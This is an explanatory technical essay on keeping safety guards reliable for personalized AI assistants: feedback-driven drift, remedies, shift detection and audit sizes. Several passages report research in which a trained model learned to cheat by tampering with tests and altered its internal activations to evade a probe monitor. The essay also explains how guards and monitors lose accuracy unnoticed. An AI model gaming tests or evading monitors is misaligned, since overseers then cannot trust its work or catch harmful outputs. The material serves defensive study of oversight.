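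In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's assistant to earn heart reactions. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, which happens to match the preference assumed above. The share of responses containing the word rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the most heavily trained version. Two rounds of the idealized calculation would give the same increase, although the actual training worked differently. Unneeded farewells are only a nuisance, but harmful text that users liked as much would have the same advantage.

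In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied classifiers that are closer to guards because they look for misconduct. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems where it could cheat by tampering with the tests, and penalized it whenever a fixed monitor flagged a response. The monitor was either a probe or a larger language model that judged the text. In most runs the model learned to cheat anyway, and the monitors became less accurate as training went on.

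For comparison, Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that made random errors. At 70% or 90% accuracy, the simulated monitors stopped cheating as well as or better than real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training. This supports the earlier point about random errors and means that a guard's benchmark accuracy is a poor guide to how well it will hold up as a training filter. Four judges scored about the same before training, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy during it.

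The experiment also compared penalizing flagged responses (the low-rating route) with dropping them (the filtering route). Under penalties, the generator learned to change its internal activations so that the probe no longer detected its cheating. Dropping flagged responses prevented this, but the generator still learned to cheat in ways the probe had missed from the start. With judges that read only text, as an isolated guard does, dropping was no better than penalizing. A developer therefore can't rely on dropping blocked responses to avoid the problem.

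The study used only one small model, and its training directly rewarded successful cheating. A personal assistant's training would create similar pressure only if its user kept rewarding harmful answers.

### What the remedies cost

The table roughly compares remedies for the same invented user. Each row shows the result after five rounds, assuming the user favours harmful responses two to one and each guard misses 10% of the original generator's harmful responses.

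| What the generator trains on | Harmful-output rate | Miss rate | Leak rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses that the deployed guard passed | 6.1% | 100% | 6.1% |
| All responses, whatever the guard decided | 39.5% | 10% | 4.0% |
| Responses that a separate guard passed, with unrelated errors | 6.1% | 10% | 0.6% |
| The same, but the deployed guard misses 60% of what the separate guard missed | 6.1% | 60% | 3.7% |
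| One quarter passed responses, three quarters the base model's own | 1.7% | 18% | 0.3% |

Part of keeping verdicts out of the user's reward is easy, because the developer can discard any rating that a user gave to a block notice. Little is lost, since complaints about false alarms can still go to the people who review the guard. But if the developer then drops the blocked responses, the verdicts still affect the training data. To remove their influence completely, the developer has to train on the blocked responses too, using a model to predict how the user would have rated them. In the second row, which shows the result, the guard keeps its 10% miss rate, but 39.5% of what the assistant writes is harmful, and the developer has knowingly trained on harmful text.

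A less drastic option is for the developer to exclude a request and all its responses from training if the guard blocks any of them. The generator then cannot learn which ways of answering that request get past the guard. However, the assistant also learns nothing about the user's preferences on sensitive subjects, which would be a real loss for a nurse or a locksmith.

Even without a guard, users' reactions discourage refusals. Han and colleagues found that their model for predicting whether users would react with a heart sometimes gave valid refusals low scores. Filtering its training data with a lightweight safety classifier barely helped, so they relied on a separate reward from a safety model trained on expert labels. Safety scores still fell somewhat when they added the reward for hearts.

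A second guard can do the filtering while the deployed guard stays out of training. If the two guards' errors were unrelated, this would cut the leak rate in the table from 6.1% to 0.6%. But Karne found that real guards share many blind spots. Wong and colleagues found that the judge used in training lost 43% of its accuracy, while three judges not used in training lost 34%, 33% and 30%. These figures come from three runs and are imprecise, and stronger judges might have lost less accuracy. Even so, a second guard probably protects much less than it would if the errors were unrelated.

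The separation is also hard to maintain with live feedback, because users can react only to what the deployed guard released. To keep that guard's decisions out of the training data, the developer has to generate new responses offline, filter them with the training guard and score them with a model of the user's taste. Nie and colleagues similarly generate several new responses to a user's message and keep the one their reward model scores highest. For a personal assistant, the developer would have to build and test a second guard and add a taste model for each user. The taste model would have little data on the kinds of response that the deployed guard blocks, since the user has never seen any.

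Limiting how far the generator moves from its base directly slows the growth of the kind of response the guard misses. One way to do this is to mix in responses from the original model at every round. In the refit, the missed kind stays near its starting share if the fraction of data selected, multiplied by the user's preference ratio, is less than 1. With a quarter of the data selected and a preference of two to one, the product is 0.5, and the leak rate settles at about 0.3%.

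The same limit holds back harmless preferences. Suppose the user also prefers short bulleted answers two to one, and a tenth of the original responses have that form. After five rounds, that share would reach 78% without mixing but only 13% with it. Mixing can also fail if selection is strong. Williams and colleagues made public safety data up to 75% of each round's training set, and this barely reduced the harm. Their selection kept only the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as good examples, which can give a behaviour up to 16 times its previous weight. With a quarter of the training set left for those examples, the product could be as high as 4. The safety data also came from other conversations, not from the original model's answers to the same users.

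Another way is to subtract a penalty of β × D from the reward, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base model. The best generator under that penalty gives each response a probability proportional to its base probability times e^(r/β), where r is the response's reward. Ferbach and colleagues point out that t rounds of exact selection are equivalent to a single optimization with β = 1/t. Five rounds therefore correspond to β = 1/5, which turns a two-to-one preference into 32 to one. If the developer keeps β at 1, the preference stays at two to one however long training lasts, provided D is always measured from the original base model, but it doubles every round if D is measured from the previous version. Meta's character model falls in between, since its penalty measures distance from a moving average of the original and later versions.

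Such a penalty has to be strong to work. The whole five-round shift is a divergence of only about 0.17 nats per response, so a limit loose enough for ordinary personalization could easily allow it. Wong and colleagues used such a penalty throughout, and their generator still learned to get past the monitors. Han and colleagues also used one, and found that reducing the weight on hearts effectively limited over-optimization. At a third of the original weight, the assistant no longer said goodbye over and over, but hearts rose by only 9.7% instead of 28%.

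## Detecting a fall in a fixed guard's accuracy

A guard produces no error message when it starts to miss more harmful responses. It gives each missed response a low score and releases it, as it does with hundreds of harmless ones. In the earlier case of 1,000 responses, for example, the assistant's outputs might have changed by autumn.

| | Blocked, harmful | Blocked, harmless | Passed, harmful | Passed, harmless | Miss rate |
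|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 18 | 20 | 2 | 960 | 10% |
| Autumn | 10 | 28 | 10 | 952 | 50% |

The guard blocks 38 responses both times, and even its scores could be identical. But five times as many harmful responses reach the user, and an operator could find this out only by having someone read the responses.

The guard's confidence may not reveal the problem either. In a simulation by Sahoo and colleagues, 72% of the disturbed classifier's mistakes had a confidence above 80%, and its predictions at 90% confidence were right only 56% of the time. That classifier worked from artificially disturbed activations, so the figures don't apply to a guard that reads text. But Liu and colleagues found that guards that read text can be overconfident too.

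### Monitoring the stream of scores

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tests how much an operator can learn from the scores alone. The monitor stores a guard's first 100 or 200 scores as a fixed reference and compares them with an equally long window of the latest scores. For every value v, it computes the share of scores at or below v in each set. The largest difference is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

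D = max over v of |F_recent(v) − F_reference(v)|

If 95 of the 100 reference scores are at or below 0.1, but only 70 of the latest 100 are, D is at least 0.25. The monitor raises an alarm when D exceeds a limit. Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams in which nothing changed, recorded the largest D in each, and set the limit at the 97th percentile of those values. For Llama Guard 3 with windows of 200, the limit was about 0.16, so an alarm requires a difference of at least 33 scores out of 200.

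Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a changed source. Leong used two small classifiers, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, and two guards built on language models. The changed prompts were paraphrases of harmful requests, versions in Singlish (a variety of English spoken in Singapore), harmful passages inside long harmless texts, public jailbreak prompts, and requests ending in a string of characters optimized to fool DeBERTa. The table gives the average number of changed prompts before the alarm and the share of unchanged streams that set off a false alarm.

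| Classifier | Paraphrase | Singlish | Long text | Jailbreaks | Optimized string | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28.4 | 32.2 | 24.5 | 23.5 | 36.5 | 9.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 34.6 | 33.2 | 29.6 | 24.8 | 25.3 | 2.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 69.6 | 93.9 | 47.2 | 42.4 | 27.9 | 3.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 85.6 | 83.3 | 43.9 | 27.6 | 27.7 | 8.0% |

The monitor raised an alarm in all 800 streams. Leong counts 694 (86.8%) as valid detections and excludes the other 106, where the monitor also raised an alarm before the change or on a matching unchanged stream. The long-text column is less informative than the others because the software cut each text to 1,000 characters, which removed the harmful passage from two thirds of them.

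These results make detection look easier than it would be for a personal assistant. The streams switched abruptly from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, so the scores would have changed even if the guard had classified every prompt correctly. Leong says the experiment measures a change in scores, not a loss of accuracy.

The monitor did much worse on prompts that had fooled the classifier. Leong selected 22 requests whose optimized strings made DeBERTa score them as safe, and the monitor on DeBERTa failed to detect them in 38 of 40 runs. Successful strings lowered DeBERTa's scores to about 0.01, which is typical of a harmless prompt. The same requests had an average score of 0.78 on Llama Guard, but its monitor detected them in only 14 of 40 runs. With so few prompts, these results illustrate the problem more than they estimate a detection rate.

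### Adjusting the decision rule after an alarm

After an alarm, Leong's system tries to correct the rule that turns scores into verdicts. It uses conformal prediction, which lists every plausible label for a text and gives a verdict only if there is exactly one.

The system starts with texts whose correct labels the operator knows. For each one, it computes 1 minus the probability that the guard gave the correct label, so a high value means a poor fit. It then sets a cut-off q so that 90% of these values are at or below it. For a new text, it keeps every label whose value is at most q. If p(unsafe) is 0.88, the value is 0.12 for "unsafe" and 0.88 for "safe". If q is 0.3, the system keeps only "unsafe" and blocks the text. If q is 0.9, it keeps both labels and abstains, so a person or another system has to decide.

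The list contains the correct label about 90% of the time if new texts come from the same distribution as the known ones. After a shift they no longer do, so the system gives each known text x a weight:

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

This ratio is high for known texts that resemble the new traffic. The system estimates it by training a small classifier to tell old texts from new ones using the guard's internal representations of them. It then limits the weights to between 0.1 and 10 and recomputes q. The next table shows how often the list contained the correct label when traffic shifted to paraphrased requests.

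| Classifier | Before the change | After it, old rule | After it, adjusted rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 39.5% | 78.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 36.5% | 37% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89% | 17.5% | 19% |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19% | 19.5% |

The adjustment helped DeBERTa but almost no other model. A guard's internal representation of a text has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so the small classifier could separate old texts from new ones perfectly. It therefore gave every known text the same minimum weight of 0.1, and equal weights change almost nothing. Compressing the representations to 32 dimensions largely fixed this for the jailbreak prompts, raising the figure from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. Leong did not measure how often the system abstained by listing both labels, and a rule that always did so would be useless even though it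 would always include the correct label.

Together, the two experiments suggest that the alarm is slow when the guard performs badly. Leong ran both on three kinds of change. Paraphrases gave all four classifiers their worst results under the old rule, and took the longest to set off an alarm for every classifier except DeBERTa. This makes sense, since a guard that gives harmful prompts low scores leaves the monitor little to detect.

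Conformal adjustment also conflicts with isolation, because if the system recomputes q from a user's recent texts, those texts change how it judges the next one. Pooling everyone's texts would keep the rule the same for all users, but their data would still change it. An alarm that only prompts an investigation avoids this conflict because it does not affect any verdict.

### Why scores and misses can move separately

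Scores can change without changing the miss rate. Suppose a user gets their assistant to tell stories, and the scores of its harmless responses rise from 0.02 to 0.10. D rises to nearly 1 and the monitor raises an alarm, but every score is still far below a threshold of 0.5, so no verdict changes. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) likewise criticizes statistical tests for shift because they can raise an alarm when a model's performance hasn't fallen.

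Leong found this with harmless traffic from several sources, including code and creative writing, which raised the monitor's false-alarm rate on DeBERTa from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the limit on representative traffic brought the rate down to 2.6%. Even the lower rates in the first table would be a burden if each user had a separate monitor. Someone who receives 30 responses a day gets through a 500-text stream in about 17 days. With a million users and a false-alarm rate of 2% to 9.5%, staff would have 20,000 to 95,000 false alarms to investigate in that time.

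The spring and autumn guards could also have identical scores but very different miss rates. Even when the scores of harmful responses do change, D may barely move because those responses are rare. If harmful responses make up 2% of texts, a change in their scores can move D by at most 0.02. A guard could then go from missing 10% of harmful responses to missing all of them without D getting near Llama Guard's limit of 0.16.

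Detectors that add up small deviations over time, such as CUSUM, can pick up smaller changes. In Leong's simulations, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov monitor detected 80% of shifts only when at least 20% of texts came from the new source. CUSUM needed only 4%, but it took about 930 texts, or a month for a user with 30 responses a day. It may not be practical on mixed traffic, where it raised false alarms constantly in one run and worked normally in another.

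*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) uses estimated errors in place of true ones. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents a monitor designed to ignore harmless shifts, with guarantees that hold under certain assumptions. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that nobody can estimate accuracy on changed data without assuming something about the change, because the same unlabelled data can be consistent with two different error rates. An operator could use a second model to estimate the guard's errors, but that model would probably share some of the blind spots that Karne found across guards.

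### How many responses an audit needs

A more reliable way to measure the miss rate is to have reviewers label a random sample of responses without seeing the guard's verdicts, then count how many of the harmful ones it passed. If the guard misses a share m of harmful responses, the probability that it misses none of n is (1 − m)^n. To support a miss rate below 5% with 95% confidence, the sample has to satisfy 0.95^n ≤ 0.05, which gives

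n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4

So the guard must catch 59 out of 59 harmful responses. *SemReuse* (2026), a paper on database queries, uses the same formula to decide how many records to check. The reviewers don't know in advance which responses are harmful, so they have to label many more than 59. The table gives the expected number of responses to label, and how long it would take to collect that many from one user who receives 30 a day.

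| Miss rate to support | Harmful responses needed, with no misses | Total to label if h = 2% | Total to label if h = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 | 2,950 (98 days) | 59,000 (5.4 years) |
| Below 1% | 299 | 14,950 (1.4 years) | 299,000 (27 years) |

Even a good guard often fails a test that allows no misses. If its true miss rate is 1%, it has a 45% chance of missing at least one of 59 harmful responses. A large rise in the miss rate is easier to detect. An auditor would expect about 6 misses among 59 at a rate of 10% and about 18 at 30%, a difference that chance would rarely produce. But a sample collected over 98 days gives an average for the whole period, so a rise in the last two weeks would barely show.

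Reviewers cannot save much work by reading only the responses the guard passed. Suppose the guard has handled 100,000 responses, with the same rates as in spring, and correctly blocked 1,800. If its miss rate is at most 5%, it missed no more than 1,800 × 0.05 / 0.95, or about 95, harmful responses among the 96,200 it passed. To support that with 95% confidence, reviewers would have to read about 3,040 passed responses and find none harmful, which is slightly more reading than the original 2,950. They would also have to check the blocked responses to know that 1,800 of them were harmful.

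Sorting responses by score can reduce reviewers' work. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes using a classifier to divide comments into groups, labelling a random sample from each group, and weighting the results by group size. The estimate is unbiased even if the classifier is poor, because people decide the labels. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) also samples more heavily, within each group, the cases where an error seems likely, then corrects the estimate for the uneven sampling. These methods save the most labelling when the missed responses have borderline scores. If the guard scores them at 0.01, they are spread thinly through the largest group, and reviewers still have to read much of it.

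A language model could do most of the labelling. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses a model's predictions as provisional labels and corrects their bias with a small sample of true labels. How much human labelling this avoids depends on the model's accuracy. If the model misses the same responses as the guard, only the human-labelled sample can reveal them, and a small sample will contain few.

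### Pooling users or testing each adapter

One user cannot supply enough responses for a timely audit, so the developer has to pool responses from many people or generate new ones with a fixed set of test prompts.

With 1,000 users, three responses from each are enough for a sample of 2,950. But suppose the guard misses 5% of harmful responses from 990 of these users' assistants and 60% from the other ten. If all the assistants write harmful responses equally often, the pooled miss rate is 5.55%, and a sample of 59 harmful responses has a 55% chance of including none from those ten assistants. The audit would give a fair estimate of the guard's overall miss rate without revealing which users it protects least. The developer could sample more heavily from users whose adapters or memories have changed most, but those users may not have the highest miss rates.

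The developer could instead run the same test prompts through each user's adapter and label the responses. This requires far fewer responses because the prompts ask for harmful content. If an adapter complies with 28.5% of such requests, as Zhang and colleagues' Llama model did after training on database queries, about 207 prompts should produce 59 harmful responses. An adapter that complied with only 1.5% would need more than 3,900 prompts to produce as many, but it would be much less of a concern. At 207 prompts each, a million adapters would produce 207 million responses, so the developer would have to test a sample of adapters or rely on automatic labels.

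A test with fixed prompts cannot measure how the guard performs on the user's own requests. An adapter might answer a blunt test prompt in plain language that the guard catches easily, but respond in the user's real conversations with indirect answers that the guard misses. The test also leaves out the effect of the user's memories unless it loads them. The responses may resemble one another, which would make 59 of them weaker evidence than 59 independent ones.

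Privacy can rule out the pooled audit. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rao, Keller and colleagues collect obstacles from three workshops and 87 papers. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and promises to business customers may also prevent sharing. Summaries protect privacy better, but they often leave out the detail a reviewer needs to tell whether a response was harmful. A developer could ask for volunteers, but people who agree to have their conversations read may use their assistants differently from those who refuse.

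If the adapter, memories and conversations stay on the user's phone, the developer has no responses to sample. The phone could run the test prompts and send back the responses, but an adapter trained on private messages might repeat parts of them, so even these responses may be too sensitive to send. The phone could instead label the responses itself and report only the totals, but it would need room for a second classifier, and nobody could check the labels.

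### Testing isolation itself

Checking that the guard is still isolated takes much less work. The two checks described earlier, one comparing the guard's recorded version and the other its verdicts on a fixed set of texts, need no human labels. They can run on each user's phone with the adapter and memories loaded, and the phone can send back the results because the fixed texts contain nothing private.

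A larger set can detect smaller changes. If a leaked memory changed the verdict on 1% of texts, a random set of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Comparing scores as well as verdicts makes the test more sensitive, especially for texts near the threshold.

The system should also record whether the guard returned a verdict. Leong asked three reasoning models to rate the safety of 100 prompts with a limit of 16 tokens per answer. All three used up the limit on reasoning for every prompt and returned nothing. With a limit of 500 tokens, they separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones perfectly. If a guard failed this way and the system treated empty answers as "safe", the system would release everything. It would still pass the isolation test because every user would get the same verdicts.

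A guard can pass the isolation test even if its miss rate on users' assistants' responses has risen, because the test uses the same texts every time. An isolated guard that missed 10% of the harmful test texts in spring will miss 10% of them in autumn, even if it now misses half of the harmful responses that users' assistants produce.

The test is more useful once an audit has found a rise in misses. If the guard's version and its verdicts on the fixed texts have not changed, the likely cause is a change in what the assistants write. The developer can then limit the assistants' drift, or retrain the guard on the new kind of text through a reviewed process such as SESG.
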